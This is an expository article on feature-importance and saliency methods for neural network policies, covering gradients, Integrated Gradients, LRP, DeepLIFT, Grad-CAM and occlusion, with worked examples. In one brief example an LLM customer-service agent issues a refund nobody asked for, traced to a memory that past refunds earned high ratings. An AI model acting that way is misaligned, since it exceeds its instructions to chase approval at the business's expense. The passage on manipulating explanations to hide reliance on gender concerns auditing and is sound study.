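# Feature-importance explanations of neural network policies: methods, faithfulness and use as a training signal

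## What does it mean to say which features mattered to an action?

A neural network policy is a function that takes an observation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's weights until its actions earn reward or match those of a demonstrator. Such policies play video games and move robot arms. Language models with access to software tools are also policies, and they cancel bookings and issue refunds. A network often has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them why it chose one action over another.

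A feature-importance explanation takes one decision by a trained policy and gives each part of the input a number for how much it mattered to that decision. The parts are called *features*, the whole set of numbers is an *attribution*, and an attribution drawn over an image is a *saliency map*. Methods compute the numbers by tracing gradients or relevance back through the network, by altering the input and measuring what changes, or by using Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players.

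Such explanations are *post-hoc* and *local*, two terms that Saulières reviews in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Post-hoc explanations are produced after training, from a network that was not designed to be readable. With an intrinsic explanation, the policy itself is readable, such as a short list of rules. Local explanations concern one choice of action in one situation, while global explanations describe the policy as a whole. Huber, Weitz and colleagues point out in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021) that a saliency map for one moment gives no information about what the agent does in other contexts.

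### From an observation to an action

Many of these policies are trained with reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent receives an observation of all or part of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The *return* is the sum of all later rewards, usually with distant ones discounted.

The last layer of a typical policy network produces one raw score per action, its *logit*. Logits can be any real numbers, so a further step, the *softmax*, turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

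$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$ in state $s$. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. With two actions, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the first action's logit minus the second's. This probability is 0.5 when $d$ is 0, 0.98 when $d$ is 4, and 0.02 when $d$ is −4.

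Some agents don't output action probabilities. A deep Q-network (DQN), the design behind many Atari agents, outputs a *Q-value* for each action and takes the action with the highest one, whereas proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that outputs the probabilities directly, as Cheng, Yu and Xing explain in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The value of the state, $V(s)$, is the average of the Q-values weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The *advantage*, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. A state can have a high value while every action in it has an advantage near zero, as on an empty road where drifting slightly left or right changes nothing.

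### What can count as a feature

For a robot, the features are usually sensor readings, such as a joint angle or the distance to the nearest wall. Its action is often continuous, such as a torque, and the probability of any exact torque is zero. For continuous actions, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) therefore attributes the mean of the action distribution to the features. For a pendulum, this can show how much the angular velocity contributed to the average torque the policy applies.

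An Atari agent receives a short stack of recent video frames. Each pixel in each frame can be a feature, but one pixel rarely means anything alone, so many methods score regions or whole objects (the ball, the paddle) instead. The person who runs the method chooses the features, and that choice limits what the explanation can show. For example, an attribution over objects can't show that the background mattered.

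With language models the features are tokens, the word fragments that the model reads, or larger units made of them. The action may also be a single token, with a logit like any other action. A tool call is a string of many tokens, but it starts with a token that opens the call, so the choice between calling and not calling comes down to one position. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* gives some evidence that the decision can turn on very little at that position: in this 2026 study of the model Qwen3-8B, resetting one internal unit there was enough to produce a call on 37.0% of the test prompts. (The study calls that unit a "feature" too. Here the word always means a part of the input.)

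For longer actions, *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability of the whole action. It first scores the components of the interaction history (user messages, the model's own thoughts, tool outputs and retrieved memories), then single sentences within them. In one case, a customer-service agent issues a refund when the user has only asked where a delayed parcel is. The method traces the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

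One tool call can also involve several decisions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The agent chooses the cancellation tool based on the airline's policy and the user's confirmation, but takes the reservation number from the user's first request. Asking which features mattered to "the action" mixes these two decisions, so the paper's method requires the auditor to specify which aspect of the call to explain.

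### The obstacle and the lamp

Suppose a vehicle can brake or drive on, and its policy receives two inputs. The input $x_1$ is 1 when an obstacle is near, and $x_2$ is 1 when a warning lamp is lit; each is 0 otherwise. The lamp worked throughout training, so the two inputs were always equal. Two policies fit this training equally well. Policy O depends on the obstacle, and its logit for braking minus its logit for driving on is $8x_1 - 4$. Policy L depends on the lamp, and its logit difference is $8x_2 - 4$.

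| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Met in training? | O brakes with probability | L brakes with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) obstacle, lamp lit | yes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| (0, 0) clear road, lamp dark | yes | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0) obstacle, lamp dark | no | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) clear road, lamp lit | no | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The policies behave differently only when the lamp fails, and then policy L drives into the obstacle 98 times in 100. The lamp is a *shortcut feature* for policy L, meaning a feature that predicts the right action in training but not in general.

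The example is a simplified variant of one in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), where two networks learn to drive by copying a human. One network's input includes the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and that network learns to brake when the light is on. Both networks reach a low training loss, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. In that example, the light is an effect of braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead presents the road hazard as the common cause of the braking and the light, which is closer to the example of the obstacle and the lamp.

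Testing on more data of the same kind does not expose the problem. De Haan and colleagues trained imitators on the Atari game Pong and, for some of them, printed the previous action on the screen. Those imitators had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations than the others but scored worse when they played.

A good attribution should distinguish O from L even though they behave identically on every training input. At (1,1), it should put all the weight on $x_1$ for O and all of it on $x_2$ for L. Attribution isn't needed with two binary inputs, because anyone can try all four combinations. It becomes useful with thousands of pixels, where there are too many combinations to try and nobody knows in advance which one to pick.

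Measuring how much $x_1$ mattered also requires a comparison with a *baseline*, a reference input that represents a feature being absent. If the baseline is (0,0), switching only $x_1$ from 1 to 0 lowers O's logit difference from 4 to −4 and leaves L's at 4, which is the right answer for both. But the switch produces (0,1), an *off-distribution input*, unlike anything the policies were trained on. The formulas in this example determine the output for that input, whereas a real network's output may be arbitrary.

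Beechey and colleagues avoid impossible inputs by averaging over states that the policy visits and that match the known features. On the training roads, however, the lamp is lit exactly when there is an obstacle, so each input can be inferred from the other. Their rule therefore splits the credit equally between the two inputs in both O and L, and the attributions no longer differ between the policies.

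### Which number is being explained

An attribution divides up one output number, and a policy has several that could be used. To see how much they can differ, suppose the penalty in the example is 1 for stopping, 100 for a collision and 0 for driving on along a clear road, and the episode ends after one decision. The table compares each quantity for policy O at (1,1) with and without the obstacle, using the rounded probabilities and assuming accurate value estimates. In the last row, the obstacle stays on the road and only the policy's input changes.

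| Quantity | What its attribution answers | With obstacle | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | What made the policy likely to brake? | 0.98 | 0.02 | +0.96 |
| Logit of braking, relative to driving on | What pushed the raw score towards braking? | 4 | −4 | +8 |
| Q-value of braking | What makes braking pay well or badly? | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Advantage of braking | What makes braking better than the policy's average? | 1.98 | −0.98 | +2.96 |
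| Value of the state | What makes this a good or bad position? | −2.98 | −0.02 | −2.96 |
| Eventual return | What does the policy gain by having this input? | −2.98 | −98.02 | +95.04 |

The obstacle lowers the value of the state, yet having it in the input raises the return by 95 points. Stopping lowers the return by 1 whether or not anything is in the way, so an attribution of braking's Q-value gives the obstacle zero credit, even though the obstacle is the only thing policy O responds to. The obstacle changes the Q-value of driving on, from 0 to −100. An explanation of a choice therefore generally has to include the alternative. Liu and colleagues' method for tool calls does this by attributing the logit margin between the action taken and a version of it without the commitment in question.

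Beechey and colleagues give an example of the same divergence with less drastic numbers, in which a vehicle follows road signs that each show a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right, with ten miles to go, and the vehicle turns right. Their method gives the sign's direction three different scores here, all correct, because each is for a different quantity. The direction scores +0.25 for the probability of turning right. It scores 0 for the return, because the left-hand route is equally long. It scores −0.25 for the predicted value, because on this route a right-pointing sign appears only far from the goal.

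Researchers risk mixing these up. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), a conference paper by the same three researchers, argues that attributions of a value function explain its predictions, not the agent's behaviour or performance. Their later paper illustrates this with an agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so every state has value zero and every square gets an attribution of zero, including the two squares with the opponent's marks that force the agent to block.

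In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained a network with separate streams for value and advantage on the Atari racing game Enduro. The value stream's saliency map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream's map was faint until a car was immediately in front. The paper shows only two moments from one game, but the pattern is what one would expect from the definitions of value and advantage.

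A feature's measured importance even depends on whether its effect is measured on the logits or the probabilities. When an action's probability is close to 1, the softmax is almost flat, so a feature can change the logits a great deal while barely changing the probability. For example, doubling the logit difference from 4 to 8 raises the probability only from 0.98 to just under 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports sharper saliency maps from logits than from softmax outputs, though a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate.

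### Faithful and plausible

Suppose someone runs an attribution method on policy L at (1,1) and the obstacle gets a high score. That score looks right, because drivers should brake for obstacles, but it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. For an attribution, faithfulness means how well the scores match the features that the output depends on. A faithful attribution for L would assign all the importance to the lamp, and a person who saw it might well blame the explanation method for a fault in the policy.

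People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation's usefulness does not establish its faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, yet every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning. Since nobody can observe that reasoning directly, researchers use proxies for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

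One such assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify in earlier work without endorsing it, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. On that view, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently is unfaithful. Whether this objection applies to O and L depends on which inputs are compared. They behave alike on the training inputs, so an attribution that distinguishes them would count as unfaithful, but the objection no longer applies when all four inputs are included, because their behavior then differs. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will be faithful everywhere, and would prefer to assess degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and regions of input.

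Attention weights are another kind of evidence about which features mattered. Many networks contain attention layers, which compute a weight for each input position and use the weights to combine information from those positions. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added an attention module to an Atari agent and drew saliency maps from it, with game scores similar to those of the original design. The weights are part of the network's own computation and need no baseline. But they are the same whichever action is being explained, and a large weight shows only that information from a position was included, not that later layers used it. Several studies from 2019 cast doubt on attention as a faithful explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg want it tested in the same way as any post-hoc method.

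## How do gradient and propagation methods score the features behind an action?

Anyone who has a policy's weights can compute how its output changes with its input, using the same kind of computation that training required. Gradient and propagation methods start at a chosen output and work back through the layers to give each feature or region a score. Because they need the weights, they don't work on a policy whose owner releases only its actions.

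### The gradient and two variants

The plain gradient scores feature $i$ of an observation $x$ as $\partial f/\partial x_i$, where $f$ is the output being explained. This is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The derivatives of several outputs form a matrix called the *Jacobian*, and reinforcement learning papers often call maps computed from it Jacobian saliency.

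Policy L, which brakes when the lamp is lit, has the logit difference $8x_2 - 4$. The gradient of that difference is (0, 8) everywhere, so the obstacle scores 0 and the lamp scores 8. The gradient of the braking probability $p$ is the same vector multiplied by $p(1-p)$. At (1,1), where $p$ is 0.98, the lamp scores only about 0.14. If the lamp were half lit and $p$ were 0.5, it would score 2. The lamp alone determines the output in both cases, but its score falls as $p$ approaches 1 because the softmax is nearly flat there. This effect is called *saturation*. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the extreme case of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ its gradient is zero, although increasing $x$ from 0 is what raised the output to 1.

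The Enduro maps by Wang and colleagues show the absolute gradient of the value stream's output and of the best action's advantage, so they don't show whether a pixel pushed the output up or down. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) and the survey by Cheng and colleagues describe the maps as gradients of the output logits, but the network outputs Q-values and has no softmax over actions. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) drew the same kind of map for the value and the policy of an agent in a shooting game. It found that both maps centred on the monster and took this as a sign of reasonable learning, which is a judgement of plausibility.

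For a continuous action, one can differentiate the mean action instead, which gives a separate map for each motor or wheel. Many such policies use a tanh function to keep their output within the motor's limits, so saturation again shrinks the gradient near those limits. At 99.5% of the maximum torque, the slope of tanh is about 0.01.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, giving $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this is the feature's exact contribution (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*). For L at (1,1), the scores equal the derivatives because both inputs are 1. At (0,0), every score is zero, even though L drives on because the lamp is dark.

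*SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

SmoothGrad removes speckle from saliency maps by averaging them over noisy copies of the input. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that its inventors found the sharpest maps when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values. In policy L, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ raises the lamp's score for the braking probability from 0.14 to about 0.31, because some noisy copies land where the softmax is steeper. The average therefore describes a neighbourhood of the input instead of the input itself. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), conjectures that the speckle comes from gradients that fluctuate from point to point, but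 allows that the sharpening may have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

### Integrated Gradients

Saturation matters less if one adds up the gradients on the way to the input instead of taking only the last one. Sundararajan and colleagues' method, *Integrated Gradients*, moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

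For the braking probability of policy L, with the baseline (0,0), the lamp's gradient is 0.14 at both ends of the path, 0.84 at one quarter and three quarters of the way along, and 2 in the middle. Its average over the path is 0.96. The obstacle's gradient is zero throughout, so the attribution is (0, 0.96).

Those scores add up to the change in the braking probability, from 0.02 at the baseline to 0.98 at the input. This property is called *completeness*:

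$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points. For the lamp, one point at the input gives 0.14, two points give 1.07, and ten give 0.962, against an exact value of 0.964. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the exact value for real networks, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding points if the two differ. This check catches numerical error, but it can't show that the credit went to the right features, since many other ways of dividing the credit give the same total.

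The scores depend heavily on the baseline. A feature that equals its baseline value scores exactly zero, however the policy uses it. If L drives on at (0,0) and the baseline is also (0,0), the lamp scores zero again. With the baseline (1,1), it scores −0.96 for braking, which sensibly explains why L did not brake. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero output and no signal in it, such as a black image for object recognition. The choice is less obvious for a video game, where a black patch of the screen may carry information. The path from the baseline to the input can also be a problem, because it can pass through inputs that were absent from training. L was trained on (0,0) and (1,1), but the path between them includes a half-lit lamp, which it never encountered.

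Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient can violate this axiom when the network's output saturates. A second axiom, *implementation invariance*, requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. This is a form of the assumption about identically behaving models that Jacovi and Goldberg describe without endorsing. Only methods that integrate gradients along some path satisfy these axioms and a few others, including completeness. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

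Methods that satisfy the axioms can give different scores if averaging over several paths is also allowed. Suppose a vehicle's braking force is the smaller of two sensor readings, 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated Gradients gives the first reading all the credit, because raising the second doesn't change the output at any point on the path. A Shapley calculation gives each reading half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

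### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with an amount of relevance at the chosen output and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each unit contributed. It repeats this down to the input. If $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight into unit $j$ of the next layer, and $R_j$ the relevance that unit $j$ already has, then

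$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A common variant, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive weights. For a unit that computes $3a - b$, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1, the rule with $\epsilon$ assigns a share of 3/2 to $a$ and −1/2 to $b$, while the $z^+$ rule assigns everything to $a$. In an explanation of braking, the $z^+$ rule would therefore omit any evidence for continuing to drive that enters through negative weights.

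*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient times input when all the activation functions are piecewise linear. These include ReLU, the usual choice in vision networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The equivalence holds for the LRP rule with signed weights, but the $z^+$ rule gives different maps. Huber, Weitz and colleagues used a variant of LRP to make saliency maps for a Pac-Man agent.

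*DeepLIFT* compares every unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input. Under its *Rescale* rule, a nonlinear unit with input $u$ and output $v$ gets the multiplier $\Delta v/\Delta u$ in place of a derivative, where each $\Delta$ is the difference from the baseline. Multipliers combine through the layers as derivatives do, and a feature's score is its overall multiplier times its own difference from the baseline. For L at (1,1), the logit difference rises by 8 from the baseline (0,0) and the braking probability rises by 0.964, so the multiplier is 0.964/8, or about 0.12. The lamp's weight is 8 and its input rises by 1, so its score is $(0.964/8) \times 8 \times 1 = 0.964$. Here DeepLIFT gives the same score as Integrated Gradients without summing over points.

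The original DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), also shows how the method improves on gradient times input at a threshold. Its example is a unit that outputs the amount by which a reading exceeds 10. When the reading is 9.9, gradient times input gives it a score of zero. When the reading is 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but gradient times input gives the reading a score of 10.1 and the unit's bias a score of −10. DeepLIFT gives the reading 0.1. A second rule, *RevealCancel*, handles the positive and negative parts of a unit's input separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that this rule averages the positive part's effect with and without the negative part, so that opposing influences do not simply cancel out.

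The price is implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At the input (3, 1), $f$ and $g$ both output 1. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, while DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for $f$ and (2, −1) for $g$. Two training runs could in principle produce policies that act identically in every state but get different DeepLIFT scores. This is a fault if the scores are supposed to describe the function, but perhaps not if they are supposed to describe the steps by which the network computes it.

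Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied DeepLIFT to a policy that drives a small robot car from camera images. The policy outputs two continuous commands, one per wheel. DeepLIFT gives every pixel a contribution for each colour channel and each wheel, and the researchers add up the absolute values to get one map. Taking absolute values discards the direction of each effect, so a patch that speeds up both wheels can get the same score as a patch that turns the car by speeding up one wheel and slowing the other. Yao and colleagues needed maps throughout a training run, and they chose DeepLIFT because they considered Grad-CAM too coarse and thought Integrated Gradients required more computation.

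### Grad-CAM

A convolutional layer outputs a set of channels, each a small grid of activations that keeps the rough layout of the image. *Grad-CAM* scores positions on that grid. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$, and let $N$ be the number of positions. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

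Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient. It then sums the weighted channels, sets negative values in the sum to zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image to produce the map $M$. Cheng and colleagues cite 2019 work by Joo and Kim that used Grad-CAM on reinforcement learning agents.

The three convolutional layers in Wang and colleagues' Atari networks shrink a standard 84×84 frame to a coarse 7×7 grid. Each cell stands for a patch of about 12×12 pixels, which is much larger than the ball in Pong. Setting negative values to zero does little harm when the map is meant to show what supported one of several discrete actions, but it matters more for a steering command whose sign means left or right. If positive means right, the map leaves out every region that pushed the car left, and showing those regions requires a second map of the negated command.

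| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Cost for one output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | Nothing more | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | A noise level and a number of copies | One forward and one backward pass per copy |
| Integrated Gradients | A baseline | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| LRP | A rule for each type of layer | One forward pass and one pass back |
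| DeepLIFT | A baseline and a rule for each type of nonlinearity | Two forward passes (input and baseline) and one pass back |
| Grad-CAM | A convolutional layer | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |

### Why a single logit is a poor target

All these methods require choosing $f$. Anders and colleagues note that, by convention, explanation maps are usually computed for the output before the softmax, which for a policy is the logit of the chosen action. Using the logit avoids saturation but introduces a different error.

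Suppose policy L's logits are $8x_2 - 4$ for braking and 0 for driving on. Adding $10x_1$ to both leaves their difference, and therefore the action probabilities, unchanged in every state. But the gradient of the braking logit changes from (0, 8) to (10, 8), so the obstacle feature $x_1$ now scores highest even though the policy ignores obstacles. Someone using these scores to check whether L had learned to brake for the right reason would wrongly conclude that it had.

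Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and training loss unchanged but can give the logit gradients any structure. They hypothesize that the logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers still look sensible because each logit also acts as an estimate of how typical an image is of its class. The gradient would then show what would make the image more typical of that class, which is different from what separates the class from others.

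To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes: an ordinary one, one with an extra training term that improved the typicality estimate, one with a term that worsened it, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy survived. Gradients from the version with the better estimate and from the penalised version were best at finding pixels that did not matter, and gradients from the version with the worsened estimate did worst. The two better sets of gradients also identified the ordinary classifier's unimportant pixels more accurately than its own gradients did, which is hard to explain if a classifier's logit gradients show what it relies on. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients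 for interpretation or, failing that, advise using them only on networks trained with one of the two helpful terms. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2% with the term that improved the estimate and to 76.6% with the gradient penalty. The experiments did not include policies.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a large image classifier. After an alteration that left the output probabilities unchanged, heatmaps for the logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while heatmaps for the probabilities did not change.

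Log-probabilities and logit differences do not have this defect, because the added function cancels. The log-probability can still saturate, however. At (1,1), the gradient of the log-probability of braking is $(1-p)$ times (0, 8), which again gives the lamp about 0.14, while the gradient of the logit difference stays at (0, 8). A logit difference requires choosing an action to compare against, and an Atari agent with 18 actions has 17 alternatives to the one it took. The runner-up is often the natural choice.

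Srinivas and Fleuret add that gradients of the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class, are also unreliable. Adding a ripple of height $\epsilon$ and very high frequency to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its gradient enormously. Integrated Gradients is less affected, because completeness limits the change in the total of its scores to at most $2\epsilon$.

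For agents that output Q-values, every action's Q-value includes the value of the state, which acts like a function added to all of them. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues measured an average state value of about 15 for one trained agent, while the best action's Q-value exceeded the second-best by only about 0.04. An attribution of the chosen action's Q-value therefore probably reflects mostly how good the state is. Attributing the difference between two Q-values removes the shared part. In Wang and colleagues' own design, the raw output of the advantage stream can also contain a term common to all actions, because the network subtracts the average over actions before it uses the advantages, so an attribution of the advantage should start after that subtraction.

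Single logits can work well in practice. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that methods like Integrated Gradients do better on logits than on probabilities, methods like Grad-CAM do the reverse, and results for plain gradients vary. Perhaps the shared term is often small in classifiers that nobody has tampered with, but a logit difference would remove it in any case.

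### Directions the training data leave open

Some ambiguity remains even with a better target. If the obstacle and the lamp always appear together on the training roads, training determines only their combined effect, not their separate derivatives. Anders and colleagues show that when the data vary along only a few of the possible directions in a large input space, for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on all the data and has almost any chosen gradient map. The same holds for gradient times input and for LRP with signed weights.

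Anders and colleagues' simplest example is a bank's credit model with a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the model's score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender seem unimportant. The new gradient correctly describes the new function, whose score would change sharply if someone's taxes were not 0.4 times their income, but it is a poor guide to how the model treats actual applicants. They propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data vary. In the example of the obstacle and the lamp, that would split the credit equally, as Beechey and colleagues' averaging does.

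### Attributions in a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied Integrated Gradients to an agent that plays CoinRun, then tested their findings by editing its network. CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent must avoid saws and enemies to reach a coin. The agent sees one 64×64 image at a time. Its network outputs action probabilities and a value that effectively estimates the chance of finishing the level.

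"Understanding RL Vision" used integrated gradients to attribute a network's value estimate to a hidden layer instead of to the pixels. It used the third of five convolutional layers, which responded to objects, making the scores easier to read. The baseline was a layer with every activation at zero, and ten points approximated the integral. The paper then grouped the layer's channels into a few directions that tended to receive credit together, and labelled each direction by looking at the images that activated it most. Coins mostly raised the value, and saws and enemies mostly lowered it. The maps also explained some errors, such as a frame where the estimated chance of success fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a saw.

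To check the labels, the researchers changed the weights so that later layers no longer received the direction labelled "buzzsaw", and ran the original and edited agents on 10,000 levels each. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures stayed about the same. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. It also raised failures caused by enemies moving right, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can turn around. The attributions were for the value, not the actions, so the edits add evidence that the labelled features also affect the agent's behaviour in the predicted way.

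The edit only partly blinded the agent to saws. When the researchers made saws invisible to the original agent, it failed on them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited agent must still have been detecting many saws by a route that the attribution had not revealed.

Hilton and colleagues also report scores they could not fully explain. For example, a saw received positive credit at one position and negative credit at the position next to it. Their best guess is that correlated features cause this. If a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of a level, and the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions predict equally well during training, but in the second the wall appears to lower the value.

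## How do perturbation and surrogate methods score them?

Perturbation methods change part of the input, run the policy again and compare the outputs. They don't need weights or gradients, so they also work on non-differentiable agents such as the chess engine Stockfish. If only the policy's actions are available, these methods can still test whether each change alters the action, but probabilities or Q-values give finer scores.

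The methods share a recipe:

1. Divide the input into regions, such as squares, objects or words.
2. Hide one or more regions behind a fill, such as grey, black or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the policy on the altered input.
4. Turn the changes in the output into a score for each region.

Surrogate methods go one step further, fitting a simple model to the results and taking the scores from that model.

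For policy L at (1,1), setting the lamp to 0 lowers the braking probability from 0.98 to 0.02, so the lamp scores 0.96. Setting the obstacle to 0 changes nothing, so the obstacle scores 0. The plain gradient gave the lamp only 0.14 because of saturation. Masking avoids this problem by making a larger change to the input. However, the fill value acts as a baseline, so a feature that already equals it scores zero.

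### Hiding one region at a time

The oldest of these methods is *occlusion*. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded how a classifier's output changed. They wanted to know whether the classifier had located the object or was using its surroundings. If $x_{\setminus r}$ is the input with region $r$ covered, the score is

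$$S(r) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r})$$

A grey square also adds something to the image. Greydanus and colleagues point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that it introduces new colour and edges, which might even make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. They blur a small area instead:

$$x' = x \odot (1 - M) + B \odot M$$

Here $B$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M$ is a soft spot that fades out around the chosen pixel with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. In Pong, this smears the ball and makes its position less certain. The score is half the squared change, summed over the logits $z_a$ of all actions:

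$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(z_a(x) - z_a(x')\big)^2$$

Applying the same formula to the value estimate gives a second map. Squaring removes the sign, so neither map shows whether a region supported the chosen action or counted against it. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues tested have a memory of earlier frames, but the method blurs only the latest one. A ball that the network has been tracking could therefore get a low score.

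*Object saliency* hides whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find the objects by *template matching*, which slides a small picture of each object over the frame and looks for close matches. They then paint one object at a time in the background colour and compute

$$S(o) = Q(s,a) - Q(s_{\setminus o},a)$$

for the chosen action $a$. A positive score marks what they call a "good" object, one that raises the expected return, and a negative score marks a "bad" one. In Ms. Pac-Man, a nearby ghost might get a large negative score. But if the ghost lowers the Q-value of every move by the same amount, it has no influence on which move the agent picks.

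### Hiding several regions at once

Suppose a third policy, E, brakes if either the obstacle or the lamp is present, with a logit difference of $8\max(x_1, x_2) - 4$. At (1,1), hiding one input leaves the other, so the braking probability stays at 0.98. Occlusion therefore scores both inputs zero, even though hiding both would make E drive on. Two methods handle such cases by hiding random combinations of regions.

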